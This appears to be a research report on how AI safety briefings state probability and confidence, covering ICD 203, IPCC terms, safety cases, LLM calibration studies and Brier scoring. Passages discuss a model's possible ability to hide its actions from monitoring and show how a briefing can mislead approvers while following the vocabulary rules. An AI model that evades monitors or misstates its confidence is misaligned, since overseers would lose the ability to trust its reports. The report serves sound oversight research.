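Test results can also overstate a danger. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three attempts are too few to conclude much about either model, but the large gap between models with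 similar scores suggests that an approver shouldn't treat a score as a measure of what a model can achieve in a real laboratory.

### One trial in two vocabularies

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether mid-2025 AI models helped novices complete biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people finished that this difference could easily be due to chance.

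The researchers also combined the results from the separate tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

An author has to choose an event before using a likelihood term. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval closely, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and about a 13% chance that it at least doubled success.

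| Claim about a typical task | Approximate chance | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help raised success | 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| AI help at least doubled success | 13% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

Under ICD 203, an analyst might write:

> AI help very likely raised novices' success on a typical laboratory task. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one trial, few participants finished the core tasks, and newer models may perform differently.

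An IPCC team would probably start from the evidence, which is limited because there is only one trial. Likelihood terms normally require high confidence, so a cautious team might leave the term out:

> There is limited evidence that AI help raises novices' success on laboratory tasks.

The IPCC version is less likely to overstate the result, but it leaves out the 85%, so an approver could conclude that AI probably doesn't help. The intelligence version includes both the odds and the weaknesses, although an approver might remember only "very likely". Both would be better with the numbers: "We estimate that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, and values from 0.74 to 2.62 are plausible."

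The trial also shows that the choice of claim can matter more than the choice of scale. A developer could report that AI help made no significant difference to how many novices finished, that it very likely raised their success, or that it was very unlikely to have doubled it. All three statements are defensible, but they would give an approver quite different impressions. Evaluators could avoid this problem by deciding before the trial how large an effect would worry them, then reporting the chance of an effect that large.

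### Stating confidence in a safety case

If tests can't bound a very small risk, a developer has to argue in another way that the risk is small. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research programme in 2024. According to the description of the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), Anthropic's pilot report was the first such case from a leading developer. The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

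A safety case can combine evidence about several safeguards to support a lower probability of failure than direct testing can. Suppose a harmful request must get past two safeguards, and testing suggests that each fails at most 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail at most about 1 time in 10,000. Testing the safeguards separately takes roughly 600 tests, compared with the 30,000 needed to test the combined system directly.

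That calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. A skilled attacker who defeats the first safeguard may have a 50% chance of defeating the second, which would make the combined rate 0.5%, fifty times as high. The developer needs evidence of how the failures are related, which testing each safeguard separately doesn't provide.

Shared assumptions cause the same trouble in an argument. The first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act without detection. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its later claims would fail if this one did. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the models do have these abilities, which is the lowest value ICD 203 allows for "unlikely", and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is then at least 0.2%, however strong the rest of the argument is. A developer that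 wants to claim a risk of 1 in 10,000 must therefore be much more certain of its main assumptions than "unlikely" suggests.

Safety engineers already have methods for assessing confidence in a safety case, but AI researchers have borrowed little of this work, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper gives the example of a published case that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack because the model failed a set of tests. The case doesn't explain why failing the tests would make an attack impossible, so it contains no reasoning for a confidence level to describe.

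Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases tend to rely on the developer having looked for problems just before release and found none. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to build the safety case from the start of a project and keep revising it until they retire the system. An approver could then look at the history of a confidence rating and see whether it had risen because of new evidence or only because the release date was close.

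Navaie proposes more specific rules, under which researchers would keep a structured record of their uncertainties, state the remaining risk as a number, and have someone independent check their main claim. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% interval for the share with an independent check extends up to 28%, so the sample shows only that the practice is uncommon. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured records of uncertainty or numerical statements of remaining risk.

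These proposals would make a safety case easier to challenge, though requiring a number for the remaining risk could do harm if the developer had no basis for one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks safety cases can make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team asked to argue that its system is safe may look for support and neglect objections. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the team had already decided.

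One way to reduce that danger is to put the weakest assumption in the briefing, next to the conclusion:

> We estimate a 0.3% chance that this model will cause a catastrophe during its first year of release. Most of that risk comes from a 10% chance that the model can hide its actions from our monitoring. We have tested for this ability in 300 simulated tasks, none longer than a day.

The figures are invented, but an approver could use figures like these. If longer tests cut the chance of hidden action from 10% to 2%, most of the estimated risk would disappear. If the developer couldn't explain where the 10% came from, the approver would know not to trust the 0.3% either.

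## Do language models use probability words accurately?

Language models are only partly accurate in their use of probability words. The strongest models tested rank these words much as people do, and one matched words to known probabilities in almost perfect order. But in tests of smaller models, the confidence a model stated was a poor guide to the confidence its internal probabilities implied. That weakness matters most for an AI-written safety briefing, because a simple program can convert a percentage into a term from a table, but a person or the model still has to estimate the percentage.

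The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. None of the studies covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Several used only small open models, partly because some measurements require access to a model's internals.

### How models read the words

Models have improved quickly at reading probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small early models. Each question described a situation and offered two conclusions, such as "it is certain that a man takes a picture" and "it is unlikely that a man takes a picture". The wrong conclusion used a word whose probability was at least 40 percentage points from the correct one. GPT-2 was right 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for people. After extra training on such questions,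 RoBERTa reached 84%.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 agreed with people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed significantly on 12 of 17 expressions. Its median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely". GPT-3.5 was slightly closer to people, although it is the weaker model in most other respects. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the question was asked in Chinese.

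Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51 among models and 37 among people. People also disagree among themselves about that word, with some answers near zero and others near 50, which supports Kent's decision to leave it out of his table.

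The models gave most of the other words slightly higher numbers than people do. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96, so the models were roughly 5 points higher per word. Readers differ from one another by much more than that. The shift seemed larger for negative words, but only by an average of 2 points, which may be due to chance.

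Petridis and colleagues warn that even a small shift could falsely reassure readers. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance of a fault and the reader takes it to mean 20%, the reader will underestimate the risk.

They also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. A model that always answered 50 to the second question would miss the original number by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four of the smaller models missed by more than 25. Size seems to explain much of the difference. Within one family, GPT-5 missed by 4.6 points, GPT-5.4 mini by 9.0 and GPT-5.4 nano by 26.8. A developer that used a small model to save money when summarising evaluators' findings could therefore distort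 the probabilities without anyone noticing.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but no closer to human answers, and it caused some strange errors. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b put "almost certain" at 1%. Its explanation was about how rarely the question's text would occur in ordinary writing.

The 19 models were given each expression on its own. When an expression is attached to a claim, whether a model rates the claim as true can distort how it interprets the expression. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues in which models had to report how confident a speaker was. The models gave the same expression a higher probability when they rated the speaker's statement as true than when they rated it as false. People make this mistake too, but to a much smaller degree. The mistake is worrying in a system that summarizes other people's reports.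 If an evaluator writes that a safeguard will "probably" fail, but the model estimates that it will hold, the summary may understate the warning.

### How often the model is right when it says "very likely"

An approver may care more about how often a model's "very likely" answers are correct than about the number the model attaches to the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to estimate this from models' answers. They prompted models to answer questions and include phrases expressing confidence. A program then searched for the value of each phrase that best predicted which answers were right. The table compares some of the values for GPT-4o, on a set of science questions, with the averages from studies of people.

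| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| Confident | 84% | 90% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

The gap for "very likely" is large, but these values are rough. The 0% for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it used the word, and a shortage of examples is a more plausible explanation. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" also received exactly the same value, although they mean different things. The values come from an old model answering one kind of question, so they are better evidence that a model's words can mislead than of how much they mislead.

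Duan and colleagues also measured something close to resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with a more confident phrase than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 50% if the phrases carried no information. When they gave GPT-4o's phrases the values people give them, the result on a set of school mathematics problems was 41%, so a reader who trusted the confident answers would have done worse than one who ignored the phrases. Refitting the values raised the result to about 60%. On the science questions, the human values worked better than two standard ways of measuring a model's uncertainty.

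A model that uses "very likely" accurately in one subject may not do so in another. A developer would have to check the model's record on questions like those in the briefing, and there may be no such record for forecasts of rare harms.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine language models put known probabilities into words. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a catastrophic flood or a patient having cancer, clustered around a value between 5% and 95%. The model picked one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty terms, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The likelihood terms match the IPCC's, but the prompts didn't include the percentages the IPCC assigns to them.

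The researchers' calibration score measures whether a model gave stronger words to higher probabilities, and it also penalises a model for terms it never used:

score = (J / J_max) × log(k) / log(7)

J counts the pairs of cases in which the stronger word went with the higher probability (a tie counts as half), J_max is the number of pairs with different words, and k is the number of terms the model used. This measure differs from calibration in the usual sense because a model can score perfectly without any word matching its official percentage.

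Consistency is how often two answers to the same prompt agreed. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Calibration, likelihood terms | Calibration, uncertainty terms | Consistency, likelihood terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

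GPT-5.4 did much better than the other models on likelihood. The DeepSeek model almost always chose the same word when given the same case again, but its words bore little relation to the probabilities. An approver therefore can't infer that a careful term is accurate because it appears in every draft of a briefing.

No model scored above 0.40 on the uncertainty terms. All nine defaulted to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", much as American analysts seem to default to "moderate confidence". Giving the models the exact figures instead of the 100 estimates didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than with the statistics.

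These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. A model that used only two terms, always in the right order, would score just 0.36 by the formula above. The estimates also never varied much. Around a probability of 50%, they were typically about 7 points from the centre in the least certain cases and less than 2 points in the most certain, so calling them all "somewhat certain" would be uninformative but not really false. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers ranked the cases by how widely the estimates spread, instead of by the notional sample size behind the estimates.

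GPT-5.4's score for likelihood is less impressive if the aim is to follow the IPCC's scale. The model used all seven terms at least once, although the probabilities ran only from 5% to 95%. The IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for chances of at most 1%, so GPT-5.4 must have used that term for a chance of 5% or more. A reader who knew the scale would have thought the risk was at most a fifth of its true size. A model that followed the IPCC's ranges exactly would have used only five terms and scored no more than 0.83.

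Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the models' choices with reference values from the IPCC and other research. GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for seven of the others. But the errors that matter most for catastrophic risks, such as confusing 1% with 5%, hardly affect an average in percentage points.

All nine models tended to choose words that were too strong, although GPT-5.4's average bias was only about 1 point. The tests of reading would suggest the opposite, because a model that reads "likely" as a higher number than people do should need a higher probability before it writes the word. The two studies used partly different models, so the results may not really conflict. Still, the way a model reads a word may not predict how it uses the word, which is a reason to test a model on the task it will actually do.

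The models didn't consistently use stronger or weaker words for one subject than for another, such as cancer and restaurant recommendations, and the subject barely affected GPT-5.4. That could be an advantage over people, who often take a word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe. However, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical questions in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

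None of these studies gave a model the full ICD 203 or IPCC table, with its percentages, and measured how well the model followed it or how accurate the model's judgments were. A developer could easily test whether a model follows the table by asking it for a term for every probability from 0.1% to 99.9% and counting the errors, including at the boundaries, where ICD 203 allows two terms. The developer could also avoid these errors by having a few lines of ordinary code insert the term. Accuracy is harder to test because the model has to produce the probability itself and someone has to find out whether the event happened.

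### Comparing stated confidence with internal confidence

A model's wording is faithful if it expresses as much certainty as the model actually has. Researchers have a few imperfect ways to estimate a model's actual certainty, whereas nobody can directly measure a human author's.

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability the model assigns to each option before it answers. If it assigns 70% to option B, they take 70% as its internal confidence in B. This doesn't work well for open questions, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Researchers instead ask the question several times and group the answers by meaning. The more the answers agree, the more confident they consider the model to be.

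Developers of commercial models often hide the internal probabilities, so outsiders must rely on what the model writes. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods of estimating a model's uncertainty from its outputs alone. Some involve asking the model how sure it is, and others involve comparing many sampled answers. No method was best in every setting, though combining several signals usually worked well.

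*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. It asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. On the eight multiple-choice tasks, it compared the score with the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged the scores within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation across these averages was 0.48. This higher correlation would be of little help to an approver, who needs to know which particular claim in a briefing is unreliable.

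One problem is that many models gave almost every answer an 8, 9 or 10, so their scores didn't distinguish good answers from doubtful ones. Models given extra training to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, were also more overconfident. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for versions without that training.

Praise, criticism and even irrelevant text in the prompt made the models report higher confidence, which then matched their internal probabilities less closely. Instructing the models to report those probabilities didn't significantly help. If a safety team tells a model that its last draft was too timid, the next draft may sound more confident without any new evidence.

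Zhang and colleagues don't treat internal probabilities as the truth, since these can be badly calibrated too. The study also used scores, so it doesn't directly test words such as "unlikely", but a small additional experiment compared scores with verbal labels. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 nano each question 16 times and chose the final answer by vote. A simple majority was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by whether the model called itself "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. One small model isn't much evidence, but the result suggests that a three-step confidence scale can discard information a model can give.

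### Training a model to hedge

Developers can train a model to match its wording to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a set of questions and the model's own replies, without the correct answers. The study used 5,654 short factual questions, such as who directed a particular film.

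The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in each answer as the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. Suppose six answers name one director, three name another and one names a third. An answer with the first name agrees with five of the other nine, so its confidence is 56%. Answers with the second name get 22%, and the one with the third gets 0%.

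They then used a fixed table to turn the confidence into a hedge, a word or phrase that signals how sure the writer is. The table is based on studies of how people interpret such words. The last column here adds the ICD 203 terms for the same range.

| Confidence | Hedge | ICD 203, first set |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | Almost no chance or very unlikely (no term below 1%) |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | Very unlikely |
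| 20–30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | Unlikely |
| 40–55% | Possible | Unlikely or roughly even chance |
| 55–70% | Likely | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | Likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain | Very likely or almost certain (no term above 99%) |

In the more successful version of the method, a second language model rewrote each answer to include the hedge, as in "It is likely that she directed the film." The researchers then trained the original model on the rewritten answers. Preparing the data took about 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one specialised chip.

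Each answer's score is 1 minus the gap between how certain the wording sounds and how confident the model is. An answer that sounds 90% certain when the model's confidence is 40% therefore scores 0.5. The overall score is an average that counts every level of confidence equally. A model whose wording has no connection with its confidence gets about 0.5 overall.

| Model | Before training | When asked to express uncertainty | After training |
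|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Asking for hedges helped little, but training closed more than half the gap to a perfect score for the two OLMo2 models. The 13B model also improved on two other question sets, where it scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the question set.

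The scores depend on another AI system, GPT-5, which judged how certain each answer sounded and whether answers contradicted each other. The researchers checked a sample of 100 judgments of each kind by hand and found close agreement.

The trained model's answers can be odd to read. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo2 13B replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had, where a person would say they didn't know. On the main test set, the model labeled more than half of its answers impossible or almost impossible. This table would be dangerous in a safety briefing because it labels a 10% chance "impossible". But the method doesn't depend on these particular words. A different list of nine phrases worked slightly better, at 0.80, so a developer could probably use the terms in ICD 203 instead, though Eikema and colleagues didn't try that. A version they trained to predict a number scored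 0.81.

Training of this kind can't correct a mistaken belief. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it will learn to call that answer "certain". It's also unclear how the method would apply to the main questions in a safety briefing. If the question is how probable a catastrophe is, ten sampled answers would be ten probabilities, and their agreement would show how stable the model's estimate is, which is closer to a confidence level than to a likelihood. That might still be useful, because an approver would want to know that a model had answered 2% on one attempt and 30% on the next.

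### What people infer from a model's wording

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as reported by Petridis and colleagues, found that people systematically overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, whether or not the model was more accurate. This is awkward for anyone who wants briefings to explain their reasoning, as ICD 203 requires, because a model can write a long, fluent explanation for almost anything.

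Printing a number beside "unlikely" would not solve this problem. An approver could read "25%" correctly and still assume that the model has good grounds for it, even if the model has been wrong about similar safeguards before. The approver would also need a record of how often the model's earlier estimates were right.

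## Can a briefing follow the vocabulary and still mislead?

A briefing can use every likelihood term correctly and still leave an approver with the wrong impression. A reviewer can check compliance by comparing the text with the rules, but checking accuracy requires finding out which claims came true, and few organisations do that. Honesty is even harder to check, because it depends on what the writer believed.

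### Three writers and a hundred claims

Two hypothetical writers assess the same 100 claims about AI models, 70 of which later prove true. Writer A gives every claim a 70% chance and calls it "likely". Writer B gives 50 claims a 90% chance ("very likely") and the other 50 a 50% chance ("roughly even chance"). In B's first group, 45 claims prove true, and in the second, 25 do.

Both writers use the terms as ICD 203 defines them, and both are perfectly calibrated, but an approver can tell which 50 claims to doubt only from B's briefing.

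The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used for the tournament forecasts, captures this difference. Averaged over N claims with stated probabilities *f* and outcomes *o* (1 for true, 0 for false), it is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Writer A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Writer B averages 0.09 on the "very likely" claims and 0.25 on the others, for a better overall score of 0.17.

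The score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Base-rate uncertainty is the share of claims that are true multiplied by the share that are false, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It depends on the claims, so it is the same for every writer who assesses them. The other two parts require grouping the claims by stated probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each group and the overall share. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of true claims.

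Writer C has the same two groups of claims as B but swaps their labels. C writes "very likely" for the 50 claims of which 25 are true, and "roughly even chance" for the 50 of which 45 are true.

| Writer | Base-rate uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

C has the same resolution as B, so an approver who knew C's record could swap the labels. Without knowing that record, the approver would be better off with A. All three would pass a compliance check, because each chose the right term for the probability they had in mind.

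The score doesn't reveal whether A was honest. A may have been unable to tell the claims apart, or may have known everything B knew and written "likely" throughout to avoid awkward questions. But scoring gives A a reason to be candid. If A believes a claim has a 90% chance and writes 70%, A's expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if writers do best on average by reporting what they believe. A list of approved words doesn't reward candor in this way, because "likely" and "very likely" are both on it.

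### What Canada learned by keeping score

One Canadian intelligence unit kept the kind of record this requires. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts by the unit's 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic assessment office. From March 2005 to December 2011, internal versions of their reports included a number from 0 to 10 for the chance of each forecast event, but the finished reports left these numbers out. Two experts from outside the unit later determined whether the events had happened.

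The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had a Brier score of 0.074, with resolution of 0.182 and calibration error of 0.016. A forecaster who knew only how often such events happened, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240, the base-rate uncertainty. The analysts were therefore much more like Writer B than Writer A. They also made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, the range a cautious writer might use to avoid committing either way.

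The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were closer to 50% than their record justified. The underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast one step outwards on the unit's scale, for example from 75% to 90%, would have cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. They warn other organisations not to copy this correction without studying their own forecasts first. Applying it in a safety briefing would be reckless, because it would also change a 10% chance of disaster to 0%.

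The questions may also have been fairly easy. In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out that more than half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and that 96% looked less than a year ahead. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, rather than in St Louis. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main explanation.

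This is encouraging evidence about a small group whose managers reviewed every forecast, but weak evidence about other agencies. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) says that most intelligence organisations don't actively track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or which way they err.

### Do raters agree on what meets the standard?

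American agencies evaluate reports against ICD 203. Raters use an unpublished 26-page ODNI guide, the Rating Scale, to score each report from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (3) on most of the directive's nine standards.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different raters give the same marks. After two hours of training, 15 people with postgraduate experience in the humanities rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used eight of the nine standards, leaving out the one on changes from earlier reports. The study measured agreement in the total marks on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

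| Number of raters whose marks are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

One rater's mark is therefore an unreliable basis for calling a report compliant. The standard on visual material caused some of the disagreement, and agreement among three raters rose to 0.76 without it. Experienced evaluators might do better than these novices, though real reports are probably harder to judge than invented ones.

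Raters can agree about a report's quality and still be wrong. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments gave some support to the first two, provided the evaluators were trained. They left the third, which matters most to an approver, for a later study.

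van Gelder, who belongs to the same research group, criticises the Rating Scale for what it may reward. A tired rater can check that a report has a passage separating evidence from assumptions without asking whether the passage does so correctly. The scale also attaches no number to the standard on accurate judgments. Its levels for that standard are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a manager who adds up the marks will leave accuracy out unless somebody invents a number for it. And if the marks are simply added, a report with terrible logic can make up the loss elsewhere.

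The raters in the 2019 experiment had similar complaints. One said that a report got a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, while one with a bad explanation was penalised. If raters apply the scale this way, writers are safest giving the term without their reasons, even though the standard is meant to make analysts explain their uncertainty.

Intelligence staff seem less troubled than the researchers. In interviews cited by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, officials generally viewed ICD 203 favourably, and younger analysts were the most enthusiastic. Respondents to a Defense Department survey cited by DoD OIG named gaps in training as their biggest problem with the standards. But a contributor to The Cipher Brief fears that the exercise itself could become "performative". Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue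 that the standards rest more on the common sense of influential insiders than on research, and could be making reports worse. They offer this as a hypothesis to test. These opinions don't show how often analysts comply, or whether compliant reports are more accurate.

### Software that checks the standards

In 2023 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, invited proposals for a programme to build AI software that comments on an analyst's draft. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. It would suggest evidence the analyst had missed and point out weak arguments, but it wouldn't write the report. Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA* links the programme to the standards on argument in ICD 203.

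In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He added that the AI would not do analysts' thinking for them. He also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written with no human involvement.

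Software should be good at checks that have a definite answer. It can find a term that isn't on the list, a percentage that doesn't match its term, or a sentence that contains both a likelihood and a confidence level. It can also check whether a quotation appears in the cited document. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the nine standards. One requirement is to separate facts from descriptions. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run stop lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report that before it calls the driving "evasive". McMahon wants the human analyst to remain responsible for the result.

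Software can check a briefing's wording much more easily than it can check whether 20% is the right number or whether the writer has left out the most important claim. A US Air Force intelligence unit has posed the broader problem as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which notes that a language model can give different answers to identical inputs and can invent its sources. An approver who sees "passed the ICD 203 check" may also take it as support for the conclusion, when the software may have confirmed only the wording.

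### How to mislead within the rules

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model would let a novice complete a dangerous laboratory protocol within eight weeks at 40%. Six specialists tested the model for two days but ran out of time before the hardest step. The briefing reads:

> The model is unlikely to give novices serious help with weapons. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because six specialists tested the model.

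ICD 203 permits "unlikely" for a 40% chance, and the briefing gives its confidence level in a separate sentence, followed by a reason. A strict rater should still object, because under the directive, writers should also explain gaps in their knowledge. A rater working mechanically through a checklist would pass the briefing, and the approver would not learn that the estimate was 40% or that the most important test was never run.

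Because "serious help" is vague, the writer can also claim to have been right if a novice later completes half the protocol. Such vagueness was common even among the Canadian analysts, who generally tried to be specific. Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in their reports, 372 used words such as "could" or "might" that were too imprecise to translate into a number, and another 381 had outcomes that the experts couldn't classify clearly. So about a third of the forecasts were impossible to score properly.

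A writer can also mislead by choosing which claims to rate. A briefing could give careful probabilities for ten reassuring claims and leave out an eleventh that would worry the approver, and nobody could discover the omission by checking only the ten claims included.

The choice of claims affects the writer's record too. If Writer A added 100 near-certain claims, gave each a 99% chance and all of them came true, A's Brier score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.105. A would also appear to have some resolution, despite knowing no more about the original claims. An auditor should therefore compare writers only on the same questions, chosen by somebody other than the writers.

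Forecasting records leave out some important claims. Mandel and Barnes scored only unconditional forecasts, which excluded the 15% of judgments in the reports that were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") and the 25% that were explanations of events. Many claims in a safety briefing are of these two kinds, such as "if someone steals the model, they will probably be able to remove its safeguards" or "the model deleted the files because it misunderstood the instruction". A developer with an excellent forecasting record could still be wrong about both.

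Writers can also avoid commitment by choosing safe middle terms. American analysts seem to default to "moderate" confidence, and language models use a narrow range of terms for uncertainty. Each "moderate" may be defensible, so a reviewer who reads one briefing at a time will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to compare many briefings to see that well-supported claims and guesses have the same label.

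A label can also hide how little the writer checked. In a research log from March 2026, The Infrastructure Mindset (2026), a website about engineering and AI, assessed a claim about ICD 203 itself, including that its scale runs from "remote" to "almost certain". It rated the claim "likely (55–80%)" with "high" confidence, and wrongly stated that "remote" is not an ICD 203 term. The directive gives "remote" as its second term for a chance of 1–5%.

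The log was close to a model of good practice in its format. It gave likelihood and confidence separately, rated its sources, set out the reasoning in steps and listed the gaps. One gap was that the researcher had been unable to read the directive's PDF, which was dismissed as making no material difference. Reading the table would have prevented the mistake. "Likely" was also the wrong kind of word, because it was used to mean that the claim was largely correct rather than to give the chance that it was true.

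Later that month, The Infrastructure Mindset published another assessment, which correctly confirmed that ICD 203 has nine standards. It was also labelled "high" confidence, and the researcher had again been unable to read the directive. A reader who saw only the labels could not have told which assessment to trust.

The Infrastructure Mindset's *Resources* describes a set of instructions, offered on the site, that tells AI agents to follow methods from ICD 203 and the IPCC. In *About*, the site's owner, Moore, describes his work as a collaboration with AI research tools. The site doesn't state whether a person or an AI wrote the log, and a careful person could have made the same mistake when filling in the form, so the mistake is no evidence of how well AI systems apply the directive.

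### When one model writes every briefing

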